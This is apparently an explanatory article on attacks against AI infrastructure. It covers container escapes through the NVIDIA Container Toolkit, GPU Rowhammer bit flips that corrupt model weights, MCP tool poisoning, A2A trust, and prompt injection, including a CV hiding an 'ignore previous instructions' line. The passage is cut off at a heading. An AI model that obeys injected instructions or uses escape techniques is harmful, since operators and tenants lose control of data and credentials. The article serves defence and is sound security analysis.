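# Attacks on the infrastructure of AI systems: containers, operating systems, APIs, the Model Context Protocol and agent-to-agent protocols

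## What an AI workload is made of, and who attacks it

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. It needs a program to load it onto a computer, usually one with graphics processors (GPUs), take in requests and send back answers. Other programs connected to this one include the application people type into, the service that checks who may use the model, and the tools a model uses to search a database or send an email. Some are AI agents, programs that let a model choose the next step and carry it out with tools. An AI workload is the software that serves a model or runs an agent, together with the machines, credentials and data it uses.

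Much of the research on attacking AI is about attacks on the model itself, such as altering an image so that a classifier misclassifies it. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that an attacker who can get into the surrounding computers often has a more practical way to achieve the same ends. Those computers run ordinary software with many ordinary flaws.

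It is hard to know how many organisations run AI workloads, and the best recent figures come from a vendor. The cloud security company Wiz examined configuration data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025. According to its *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), at least 90% of these environments ran self-hosted AI software, at least 81% used managed AI services, and at least 63% had self-hosted models. Among the organisations hosting models, 68% had at least some that came inside other companies' software, and 18% had only such models, so some may not realise that they run a model. Wiz sells protection for these systems, and its data covers only the environments it observes. A configuration scan also shows only that software is present, not that anyone depends on it.

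Security engineers usually begin with a threat model, which describes what could go wrong and who could cause it. It has four parts. Assets are the things worth protecting. Adversaries are the people who might want them, and some start with more access than others, as a paying customer does compared with a stranger on the internet. Entry points are where an adversary's input enters the system. A trust boundary separates parts of the system that have different rights or different owners, and something should check whatever crosses it. In most attacks, an input crosses a boundary where the check is missing or too weak, so it is useful to examine each boundary in turn and assume that the other side is hostile.

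### One request, from the application to the hardware

Suppose a traveller in Mountain View, California, asks a company's travel assistant what the weather is like in New York and how to drive to San Francisco airport without paying tolls.

The assistant's application adds the company's instructions and the earlier conversation to the question, then sends everything to an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. The request includes an API key, a long secret string. The receiving server identifies the sender only by this key, so a thief with a copy can run up charges in the company's name. An intruder in the application can read the conversation or rewrite the instructions.

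Many companies use models from several providers and send their requests through an AI gateway, a server that forwards each one to the right provider and holds the keys for every provider. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source example. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* explains that such a server attracts intruders because one LiteLLM installation can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini, have permissions in the company's cloud account, and connect to internal services. Everything behind the gateway accepts its requests as legitimate. An intruder who controls the gateway gets the keys and can read or alter the traffic in both directions.

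The request then reaches an inference server, a program such as vLLM or Ollama that loads a model and runs it. The server may run in an outside provider's data centre or in the company's own. While the server is running, the model's weights and the text of the requests are normally readable in memory, and requests from many users are often processed in the same batch. The operator has to trust the model file and the dozens of software libraries that came with the server.

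Inference servers commonly run in containers. A container looks like a separate computer to the programs inside it, but it is a restricted view of a shared one. The kernel, the core of the operating system, shows a group of processes their own file tree, process list and network addresses, and caps how much memory and processor time they may use. All the containers on a host call on that same kernel. The wall between them is thus only as good as the kernel's bookkeeping and the privileged software that sets each container up, and a flaw in either can allow a container escape, in which code inside the container gains control of the host. (A virtual machine, which brings a kernel of its own, isolates more strongly.)

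GPUs weaken the isolation between a container and its host. An inference server reaches the GPU through a driver, part of which runs in the kernel with full kernel privileges. Every container with a GPU therefore has a path to privileged code that most other containers lack. When several customers, or tenants, share a machine, they all depend on the kernel and the driver to keep them apart. An attacker who takes over the host can read every container's prompts and keys, and copy or change the model weights.

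### Out to a tool: the Model Context Protocol

The model has no weather data, but it can generate text that names a tool and supplies the arguments. The application reads this text and makes the call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises this step, so a tool written once can serve many AI applications.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees. It keeps the conversation and determines what the user has permitted. MCP servers offer the tools, and the host creates a separate client to connect to each one. A server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to see the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host has to enforce these limits, so the application's developers must build the boundary that the specification describes.

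The Model Context Protocol (2026) has two standard ways of connecting client and server. For a local server, the client runs a command on its own machine to start the server, then exchanges lines of text with it. The server usually has the same rights as the user who launched the application, so anyone who can change the command can run software as that user. For a remote server, the client sends each message to a single address as an HTTP POST, the kind of web request that submits a form. As with any web service, the danger is that strangers may be able to reach the server too.

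Either way, the client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it requires. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives an example that fits the traveller's question. A server offers a tool named `get_weather`, describes it as giving current weather for a location, and requires one piece of text, a city or zip code. The model selects the tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the location "New York", and the server replies that it is 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds that reply to the model's input, and the model writes the answer.

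The server's operator supplies two pieces of text that the model reads, the tool's description and the result of the call. Either could be false, and a description can contain instructions to the model, an attack known as tool poisoning. The server also receives whatever the model puts in the arguments, and it may hold its own credentials, for example for a company database. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation. The protocol does not prescribe a particular way for users to approve a call.

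MCP has spread fast. In July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, though that count surely includes many automated builds. Wiz found MCP servers in at least 80% of the environments it observed. Of the environments with MCP servers, 5% had at least one internet-facing server.

### Out to another agent: A2A

The assistant asks another firm's agent for the driving route. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for this kind of delegation. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) reduces the protocol to four objects.

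The agent card is a file, normally at a fixed path on the agent's web domain, that lists the agent's identity, abilities, addresses and login method. The assistant reads the card and uses the first listed address that it can. In Ghumare's example, it then sends a message requesting a route from Mountain View to SFO that avoids tolls. The remote agent opens a task with an identifier and a state. The state changes from submitted to working, and the task may pause if the agent needs more information or a login. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The result, here the route, is called an artifact. For a small job, the remote agent may reply with a single message instead of opening a task.

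An MCP client gets a list of tools with defined inputs. An A2A client gets much less, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed to let agents cooperate without access to one another's internal state, memory or tools. The assistant cannot find out which model the route planner uses or to whom it passes the traveller's location. It has only the card, which is the agent's description of itself. A signature can tie a card to its publisher, but a genuine publisher may still exaggerate or lie. If the assistant picks a dishonest agent, it gives that agent the content of the task, perhaps with credentials, and the agent's reply goes into the input to the assistant's model.

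Organizations have less practical experience with A2A than its list of backers suggests. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* lists AWS, Microsoft and SAP as supporters, but Wiz found A2A only a fraction as common as MCP.

### Why text can carry an attack

To answer the traveller, the model reads the company's instructions, the question, a set of tool descriptions, a weather report and a stranger's reply about the roads. The people behind these texts have very different rights, but the model receives all the texts as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words).

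An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in the model's input so that the model follows them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system beyond submitting a CV.

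In a December 2025 piece, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned colleagues against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, a name field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by fixing the structure of the query first and passing the name separately, so that the database engine never interprets it as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and instructions and data affect that prediction through the same calculation. Developers can mark which passages are data and train a model to give priority to its instructions, and both measures help. But the marks are themselves tokens, and the priority is a tendency that the model has learned, so an attacker can keep rewording until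 something gets through. Rewording also defeats filters that block known phrases.

David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. His argument applies to language models as they now work and doesn't rule out a better design. For now, it shifts the effort from preventing injection to limiting its effects. A program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority is a confused deputy, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Ordinary code outside the model should therefore decide what the model may do. One simple rule, which he takes from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. The rule is sound but restrictive. An assistant that reads email from strangers could no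 longer use its owner's privileged tools while doing so, and those tools are much of the reason for having an assistant. Code that an agent writes should be treated with the same suspicion because, as Smith and Ingram point out, attackers can steer a model into generating harmful code that the system then executes.

### What attackers want, and where they start

The traveller's request passed close to five kinds of asset. The model weights may have cost a fortune to train. A thief can run a copy without payment or oversight, and someone who alters the weights can change the answers every user gets. Prompts and outputs contain whatever people have typed, from contracts to medical questions, and other programs may act on the outputs. Provider keys give access to models at the owner's expense. An attacker who copies no data can still steal GPU time to mine cryptocurrency or for LLMjacking, which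 is using or reselling someone else's access to AI models. The last asset is the authority an agent holds: its right to send email, change records or spend money. An attacker can use this authority without stealing it, by steering the agent.

The least selective attacker is the internet scanner, who runs automated tools over huge ranges of addresses and tries to attack any machine that responds. A malicious tenant rents space on the same hardware as the victim and can legitimately run code there, which puts the kernel, the driver and the GPU's memory within reach. A malicious supplier gets the victim to install malicious code. Smith and Ingram describe a case from late 2022 in which someone uploaded a package named `torchtriton` to the public index of Python software. The name matched a component of a test version of PyTorch, a popular AI library, and the installer gave priority to the public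 copy. The package collected user names, files from home directories and environment variables, where programs often keep their keys. An attacker who writes text that an agent will read may need only a web page or a CV.

Accounts differ on what attackers want. Smith and Ingram describe attackers as shifting from conventional aims, such as gaining higher privileges, towards manipulating what an AI system produces. They draw on academic work, proofs of concept and their own experience. Wiz has more direct evidence from honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers do. Over 90 days, intruders on its decoy AI servers installed cryptocurrency miners, looked for provider keys and checked which models they could reach, which amounts to conventional theft. Wiz's record is good evidence about common attacks, but it is of little use for understanding targeted ones, because honeypots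 mostly catch scanners and someone who wanted to corrupt a particular company's model would have little reason to touch a decoy.

The decoys also caught scanners using prompt injection. Attackers sent agent frameworks text meant to make any agent with a command-line tool look up an internet address the attackers controlled. The attackers could tell from the lookup that the command had run, even if the agent's reply showed nothing. Wiz did not capture the prompts and inferred their content from the processes that followed.

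### The ordinary baseline

Data centres faced scanners, hostile tenants and bad suppliers long before they housed language models, and their standard defences are the baseline for assessing each attack on AI workloads. Patching means promptly installing fixes for known flaws. Authentication means that a server checks who is making a request before acting on it. Least privilege gives each program and person only the rights their work requires. Network segmentation divides the network so that an intruder on one machine can reach few others. Logging keeps a record that can be used to detect or reconstruct an attack.

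Wiz holds that AI has mostly amplified familiar problems, and that companies should manage it like any other part of their cloud. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Tencent security laboratory, puts more emphasis on new problems and calls malicious tool descriptions an attack with no analogue in traditional software. Both organisations offer products or tools that suit their view. They disagree less than it seems, since the Tencent report also calls many of the risks mundane in mechanism and lists open servers and leaked keys among the most serious. The new risks arise mainly where a model reads text and acts on it. In the layers below, the open question is how well existing security measures fit the new software.

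Standard defenses fit AI workloads unevenly. Patching depends on knowing what is installed, but Yang and colleagues found that vulnerability databases often lack entries for AI components and that scanners misjudge their irregular version numbers. The inference program llama.cpp, for example, labels a release `b7824`. Patches must also be applied quickly, because Wiz has seen attackers build an exploit from the published code of a fix before the flaw has received its public identifier. Authentication is often missing, and according to Wiz, Ollama, Flowise and Langflow are among the tools that ship without it. An operator can add it in an afternoon. Least privilege is harder to apply to a gateway, whose purpose is to hold many keys, or to an agent that becomes more useful with more permissions. Segmentation is similarly hard when an agent's job is to contact outside services.

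David C suggests logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. Such a log also contains all the users' prompts, so it needs the same protection as the system being monitored.

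## Containers: the NVIDIA Container Toolkit escape

In May 2025, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, researchers from Wiz broke out of a container through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA released its security bulletin on 15 July and rated the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, at 9.0 out of 10. Wiz published the full account, *NVIDIAScape*, two days later. The attack needed only a container image, the package of files and settings from which a container starts, and a three-line build file was enough to make one.

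### How a container gets a GPU

Programs load a set of libraries to talk to the part of a GPU driver that runs in the host's kernel. The libraries have to match the driver, so an image with its own copy would often fail on a host with a different driver version. Image builders therefore leave the libraries out, and the toolkit adds them each time a container starts, along with the device files through which programs reach the GPU. The container can't fetch these files itself because containers are designed to keep programs away from the host's files. The toolkit therefore runs outside the container, as root, the Linux account with unlimited rights.

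The toolkit works through lifecycle hooks, which are outside commands that a container runtime runs at set points in a container's life. Runtimes are the programs that create, start and delete containers, and the Open Container Initiative (OCI) publishes a standard for them. NVIDIA's toolkit registers several hooks. Wiz attacked `enable-cuda-compat`, which deals with mismatched versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation on GPUs. A program built for a newer CUDA than the host's driver supports can sometimes still run if its image includes a set of compatibility libraries, and the hook arranges for the container to use them.

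So a process with full privileges on the host prepared each container partly from the contents of its image, and images can come from anyone.

### How three lines became root

Images commonly define environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. One might give an inference server the path to its model file, for example. The builder intends these variables for the program inside the container, but Wiz found that NVIDIA's hook received them too. Wiz explains that `prestart` hooks run in a clean context, while `createContainer` hooks inherit the image's variables unless configured not to. NVIDIA had not configured its hook to prevent this.

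A Linux environment variable can make a program load an extra library before it starts running its own code. An attacker puts a malicious library in an image and sets this variable to point to it. When the host starts the container with a GPU, the runtime sets up the container's filesystem and then runs the hook on the host. The hook's working directory is the root of that filesystem, so a short path is enough to reach the malicious library. Linux loads the library into the hook, and the attacker's code runs as root on the host.

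The three lines in Wiz's build file chose a small public image as the base, set the variable and copied in the library. The library was harmless. It ran a command that reports the current user and wrote the result, root, to a file on the host.

The usual restrictions on containers did not stop this attack. Operators limit which kernel functions a container may call and remove dangerous privileges from its root user, but those limits apply to processes inside the container, and this code ran outside. The hook was a confused deputy, using the host's authority to carry out instructions from an image. Blocking only the one variable would have been a weak fix because, as Wiz points out, control over a privileged process's environment gives an attacker many options.

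The Zero Day Initiative, which organises Pwn2Own, published *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), which also attributes the flaw to a lack of restrictions on environment variables before the toolkit launches a hook. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe the fixed version as a bugfix release and don't mention an escape, but they list a debugging variable added to the hooks. That small change is probably the fix if giving a hook its own variable stops it from inheriting the image's variables, which would fit Wiz's account.

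### Who could use it

For this vulnerability, Wiz advises against the usual practice of patching internet-facing machines first, because the attack arrives inside the container image. A host with no open ports is still vulnerable if it downloads and runs a malicious image. An attacker might persuade a developer to try such an image, tamper with one in a repository the victim already uses, or upload one to a service that runs customers' images.

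The official descriptions don't fit this case well. NVIDIA's score, listed in the flaw's public record (MITRE, 2025), is based on an attacker who is on an adjacent network and has low privileges. The Zero Day Initiative calls the flaw local and says the attacker must already be able to run low-privileged code on the target. A customer of a GPU cloud meets that requirement by opening an account.

The danger is greatest where customers run their own images on shared GPUs, because uploading an image is normal use there and root on the host exposes every other customer's workload. If a company runs only its own images on its own hosts, an attacker has to deceive someone first. Wiz had earlier used similar escapes to reach customer data at the AI platform Replicate and the cloud provider DigitalOcean. It did not report breaking into any provider with NVIDIAScape, so its claim that the flaw is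 a "systemic risk" rests on how widely providers use the toolkit.

NVIDIA's bulletin, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), lists toolkit versions up to and including 1.17.7 as affected and 1.17.8 as fixed. The GPU Operator, which manages the toolkit and other GPU software across a cluster of machines, was vulnerable up to and including 25.3.0 and fixed in 25.3.1. (Wiz lists 25.3.1 as vulnerable too, but the bulletin and the MITRE record agree that it is not.) Administrators who could not upgrade immediately could disable the hook by setting `disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook` to true in the toolkit's configuration. This also disabled the compatibility feature, so containers that relied on it might stop working.

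The same update fixed CVE-2025-23267, a flaw in another hook that researchers at Huawei Cloud had found. A crafted image could make that hook follow a file link the attacker had planted. NVIDIA rated its severity 8.5 and listed data tampering and denial of service as effects, but not code execution.

### A helper with a history

Wiz had also reported an earlier flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, which NVIDIA patched in September 2024. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes it as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In such a flaw, a privileged program checks that a file or path is safe, but an attacker swaps it for something else, such as a link to the host's files, before the program uses it. A crafted container image could reach the host's file system this way in the toolkit's default configuration.

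Wiz disclosed that the first patch was incomplete, according to a February 2025 report on *容器逃逸*, the Taiwanese news outlet iThome's page on container escapes. NVIDIA then fixed the remaining vulnerability, CVE-2025-23359. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), after this second fix the toolkit by default no longer placed an image's CUDA compatibility libraries where programs look for libraries.

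Some users needed that feature, which NVIDIA removed in version 1.17.4 and restored in 1.17.5 through a new, dedicated hook, `enable-cuda-compat`. Wiz attacked this hook at Pwn2Own. According to the bulletin, CVE-2025-23266 affected only installations using the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing devices to a runtime, until version 1.17.5, when it began to affect the others as well. Restoring the feature therefore seems to have spread an existing weakness to the rest of the toolkit's users. The two earlier flaws had not affected CDI users.

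| Flaw | Public | What went wrong | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | File swapped between check and use | up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | Hole left by the first fix | up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Hook inherited the image's variables | up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Resource changed between check and use | up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

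The last row shows the earlier kind of mistake recurring almost two years later. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.5, and the possible effects include running code and gaining privileges. The score assumes that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, though the record does not use the word "escape". The attack is harder than NVIDIAScape because the attacker has to win a race condition. The flaw also affects GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1.

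More escapes through the toolkit may follow. huntr's *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit*, a list of bug-bounty submissions, includes several reports of such escapes between March and May 2026. All are marked duplicate or pending, so they show that people are looking for flaws but do not yet confirm separate ones. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that in August NVIDIA also patched a sandbox escape, with a score of 9.9, in a different product, OpenShell.

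### What the GPU adds to an ordinary escape

Clouds without GPUs have the same class of flaw. One example is CVE-2022-0492, in the Linux kernel. A process could name a program for the kernel to run when a group of processes ended, and the kernel failed to check properly whether that process had the right to do so. As in NVIDIAScape, software with full rights on the host acted on a setting that came from inside a container. iThome reported in June 2026 that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had warned of active attacks using this flaw, four years after its disclosure. Sometimes an intruder doesn't need a flaw because the operator has given a container access to the socket that controls Docker, as in the Kestra intrusion.

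AI hosts have all of these problems plus one more privileged component, which on many of them is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. An attacker who learns of one flaw in the toolkit can try it at any provider that runs customers' containers on NVIDIA GPUs. Because GPUs are expensive, providers have a strong reason to share each machine among tenants. The model weights that container isolation protects can also be worth more than the files on a typical web host.

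Attackers do not seem to have exploited the toolkit much so far. CISA's entry in the MITRE record, from July 2025, lists no exploitation of CVE-2025-23266, but it dates from the day after Wiz published and does not cover later months. OffSeq, a threat-tracking service, checked exploit collections as of 13 November and listed no reports of exploitation for the 2026 flaw. An escape is hard to see from outside, and a provider that suffered one might not notice or disclose it.

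The nearest thing to a real case is a breach at NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. On 6 December 2026 the company disclosed that intruders had used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to get into a container. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines and keep them apart, and that some customers' virtual machines contacted an outside system. As of 7 December nobody had confirmed a leak of personal data.

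The driver is a separate component from the toolkit, and NHN Cloud has not named the flaw or explained how the intruders got from the container to the hypervisors. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) mentions that the company disabled the API of a compromised management tool, so the intruders may have crossed with stolen access rather than through a second flaw. Still, the case shows attackers targeting GPU software in a shared AI data centre, which until then mostly researchers had done.

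### The defences and what they cost

Patching is the easiest defence and the only one that removes the flaw, but updates to this toolkit have caused problems of their own. When version 1.17.4 switched off the compatibility feature, AWS's *Release Notes Archive* told customers to change their library paths or risk losing compatibility with multiple CUDA versions. Version 1.17.7 broke some setups, and NVIDIA advised those users to hold every related package at 1.17.6 until the next release. Versions 1.17.6 and 1.17.7 both had the NVIDIAScape flaw, so anyone who forgot to lift the hold stayed vulnerable.

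Patches also take time to reach operators who rely on Linux distribution packages. NVIDIA's fix for CVE-2026-24260 was available on the day of disclosure, 1 July 2026, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-24260*. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the Amazon Linux 2023 package to 20 July. Operators who waited for it had few other protections, because Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no interim measure that meets the company's standards for ease of use. Delays can be much longer. Cybersecurity Help's *SUSE update for libnvidia-container* (2026) describes a February 2026 update that still covers CVE-2024-0132, about 17 months after NVIDIA's first fix.

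Running only trusted images would have stopped NVIDIAScape without a patch. Wiz recommends a pipeline that gives a company full control over the source and integrity of the AI software it runs. In practice, the company builds images in-house or approves them one by one, and configures its hosts to reject all others. Developers can then no longer quickly try a new model from a public image, and some will look for a way around the restriction. The defence also fails if an attacker gets into the company's own image repository. Providers whose business is running customers' images can't use it.

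User namespaces are a kernel feature that maps the root user inside a container to an ordinary account on the host. They are a good defence against a process that breaks out of the container, because it has few rights on the host. They would have done little against NVIDIAScape, because the hook was already running outside the container as root. Running the whole runtime without root rights would have helped, because the hook would have had only an ordinary user's rights. However, such "rootless" setups are more restrictive and harder to use with GPUs.

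A sandboxed kernel puts another layer between the container and the host. gVisor, an open-source program from Google, acts as the container's kernel and handles most of its requests itself, so a flaw in the real Linux kernel is harder to reach. Programs that make many kernel requests run more slowly, and a few don't run at all. The protection is weaker for the GPU, because gVisor has to pass GPU requests on to the real driver, and a flaw in that driver may still be reachable. gVisor also doesn't confine a setup hook that the runtime executes on the host before the sandbox starts.

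Virtual machines, including small, fast-starting ones called microVMs, make a bigger difference because they can move the toolkit itself off the host. With GPU passthrough, the host gives a virtual machine direct access to a physical GPU, and the driver, the toolkit and the container runtime can all run inside that machine. An attacker who then uses NVIDIAScape gains root only on a virtual machine they were already renting. The drawbacks are longer start-up times, memory set aside for each machine, and less flexible sharing, because a GPU passed whole to one customer cannot serve another until the first has finished. Passthrough also gives the customer more direct contact with the hardware, which makes flaws below the kernel relevant.

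Giving each tenant a whole physical machine isolates them further, because an escape then finds no other customer's weights on the host. The intruder would still be root on a machine inside the provider's network, so the provider has to keep its management systems out of reach and wipe the host before the next customer uses it. A customer who needs one GPU also has to pay for a server that may hold eight, or the provider has to leave the other seven idle. KBY Technologies suspects that the pressure to keep such hardware busy often outweighs the pressure to harden it.

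### Are containers a strong barrier?

Wiz concludes from NVIDIAScape that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and should not be the only means of isolation. It advises designers to assume that a vulnerability exists and to add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. Wiz has a commercial interest in alarming people about clouds, but the toolkit's record supports its conclusion. The toolkit has needed a serious repair every year since 2024, so a system that depends on it for isolation should have another barrier as well.

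Most of these flaws were in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit and not in containers as such, but GPU containers currently need the toolkit. A tenant on a shared machine therefore depends on it as much as on the kernel and the driver.

A better objection is that virtual machines fail too. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, October 2026) describes a flaw that Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found during a security challenge run by the cloud company Vercel. Vercel runs each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM. Yibelo sent malformed network packets from inside one and read the host's memory on Vercel's live service, about 32 bytes per packet. On his own machines, he also crashed the host with two packets and took control of it. Vercel found no sign that any report in the challenge had exposed a customer's files or secrets.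 The flaw was in the network code of the host's kernel, which even a virtual machine needs to reach the outside world, and not in the microVM software.

Helper programs on the host can also introduce flaws into virtual machines. Docker Sandboxes isolate AI agents from the host computer, and in September 2026 Docker fixed two flaws in them, rated 9.4 and 8.7. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) explains that a malicious guest could plant links that led two host programs outside the shared folder. One program served files to the guest and the other relayed its connections. NVIDIA's toolkit had a similar flaw, in which a program on the host trusted something that the guest controlled.

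Virtualisation is still the stronger barrier, because the guest has far fewer ways to call on the host's kernel. Once skilled researchers had found NVIDIAScape, it took only three lines to exploit. This matters to defenders because any customer could have copied those lines on the day Wiz published. The length of the exploit doesn't show how hard the flaw was to find, so it can't fairly be compared with the effort of finding PwnEscape, which took a specialist team and long sessions with an AI model.

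Wiz's advice is therefore right for hosts that run strangers' images, though "strong" should be read there as "stronger than a container", not "safe". A company that runs only its own images can reasonably keep using containers if it patches promptly and controls where the images come from. Someone who rents a share of a GPU usually can't tell whether they are getting a container or stronger isolation. KBY Technologies suggests asking the provider in writing how it isolates tenants from the driver and how fast it patches.

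## Host operating systems: bit flips in shared GPU memory

An attacker who escapes from a container reaches the host's operating system, as in the attack on NVIDIA's toolkit. Attackers can also target the operating system directly, usually through a programming mistake in the kernel or a driver. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto found that an attack could start instead from the electrical charge in a GPU's memory chips. Within a year, they had used this method to take full control of a host.

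### What the kernel and the driver control

The kernel uses page tables to keep processes out of each other's memory. A process refers to memory by virtual addresses, and its page table translates each one into a location in the physical chips. Two processes can use address 4096 because their tables map it to different physical locations. Neither can read the other's data, because no entry in its table leads there.

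The kernel stores every container's limits in its memory. Anyone who can change that memory can remove the limits on every container at once. No setting inside a container can prevent this, because the kernel enforces those settings.

The driver does a similar job for the GPU. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs in the kernel allocates GPU memory, passes commands to the GPU and sets up separate page tables for each process. A flaw in this code is as serious as a flaw in the kernel.

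Ordinary attacks on a host use such flaws. For example, a program might send the driver a malformed request that makes it write past the end of a buffer into other kernel memory. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which unprivileged phone apps corrupted kernel memory through bugs in Arm and Qualcomm GPU drivers. In data centres, the intruders at NHN Cloud got in through a flaw in an NVIDIA driver. A vendor can fix a driver flaw with an update, but a memory chip that loses data when a program reads it in a certain pattern is much harder to fix.

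### How Rowhammer works on a GPU

DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, stores each bit as a charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row many times a second. Reading a row requires activating it, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates one row thousands of times before its neighbours' next refresh, and a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit. The attacker only needs permission to read the row they hammer, but the flipped bit may be in a row that belongs to someone else.

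Google researchers showed in 2015 that Rowhammer could give an attacker kernel-level privileges on Linux machines, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. They attacked the main memory used by CPUs. Separate graphics cards have their own memory, usually a type called GDDR. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first bit flips in this memory, on an NVIDIA card.

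The researchers first had to find out which addresses belonged to neighbouring rows, since NVIDIA does not publish this. Memory chips consist of banks, each of which can have only one row open at a time, so reading from two rows in the same bank takes longer than reading from two in different banks. The researchers timed many reads and worked out the layout from the delays.

Activating memory rows fast enough was harder, because a GPU takes about 300 nanoseconds to fetch something from its memory, four or five times as long as a CPU. A single thread produced about 100,000 activations in the 22 milliseconds between refreshes. GPUs run thousands of threads in parallel, and the researchers got close to 500,000 activations by spreading the work over many of them.

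The researchers needed that many because the memory chips have a defence called target row refresh, which tracks the most heavily used rows and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. On the card they tested, it could track 16 rows in each bank, so they hammered at least 17 at once, in time with the chip's refresh cycle, and it failed to track some of them. A bit also flipped only after at least 12,300 activations of a single row. Divided among 17 rows, the single thread's 100,000 activations come to fewer than 6,000 each, while 500,000 come to about 29,000 each.

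The card was an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out, with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The researchers hammered four memory banks, about half a gigabyte in total, and found eight bits that flipped, with at least one in each bank. The same methods produced no flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU that uses a different kind of memory, HBM.

### What one flipped bit did to a model

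An attacker can exploit even eight weak bits in half a gigabyte by choosing what data is stored there. In the experiment, the attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the victim's software used a popular memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory. The attacker found a weak bit in their own memory, then freed the piece that contained it. The victim's model loaded into that piece, and the attacker hammered the rows they still held next to it.

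The victims were five well-known image classifiers with weights in a 16-bit floating-point format. One bit gives the sign, five bits give an exponent *e*, and ten give a fraction *f*. For ordinary values, the weight is

(−1)^sign × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024).

For example, a weight of 0.03125, or 2^−5, has an exponent field of 10 (01010 in binary) and a fraction of zero. The table shows how this weight changes when a bit flips in each of the three positions that the researchers hit.

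| Bit that flips | Stored bits afterwards | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01010 0000000000 | 0.03125 |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0 01010 0000000001 | 0.03128 |
| Seventh bit of the fraction, counting from the lowest | 0 01010 0001000000 | 0.03320 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 0 11010 0000000000 | 2048 |

The last flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. Nearly all the weights in a typical network are smaller than 1, and their highest exponent bit is 0, so an attacker who can flip that bit to 1 hardly needs to choose which weight to hit. The network multiplies its signals by the enormous weight and passes the result to later layers, where it dominates the other values.

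ResNet50, one of the five models, fell from 80.26% accuracy to 0.08% with one such flip and to 0.02% with another. The test has 1,000 categories, so guessing would score about 0.1%. Flips in the fraction changed each model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each flipping a different weight, but on average eight attempts were enough to reduce a model's accuracy by over 99%. Lin and colleagues did not achieve this with 32-bit weights because none of their flips fell in the right position.

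This is a crude form of sabotage, because an operator would soon notice a model that is almost always wrong, and reloading the weights would restore it, at least until the next attack. The experiment also tested only image classifiers. It mattered more as evidence that a GPU customer could change someone else's memory.

### From the GPU to the host

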